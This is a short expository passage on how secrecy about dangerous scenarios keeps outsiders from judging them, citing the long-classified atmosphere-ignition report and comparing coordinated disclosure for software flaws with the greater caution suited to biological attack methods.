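Secrecy also keeps readers from telling apart a writer who is withholding a sound scenario and one who has none, so they have little reason to become more worried when someone merely says that a scenario exists. It can hide reassuring arguments too. According to Nautilus, the report on igniting the atmosphere remained classified until 1973, so for 27 years outsiders couldn't check the calculation meant to reassure them.

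Writers can partly avoid this problem by naming the step that needs guarding without explaining how to carry it out, or by showing the details to a few independent experts. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. This works because a software company can repair most flaws within weeks. A new vaccine usually takes much longer, so someone who discovers a biological method of attack has a stronger reason to share the details only with people who can act on them.
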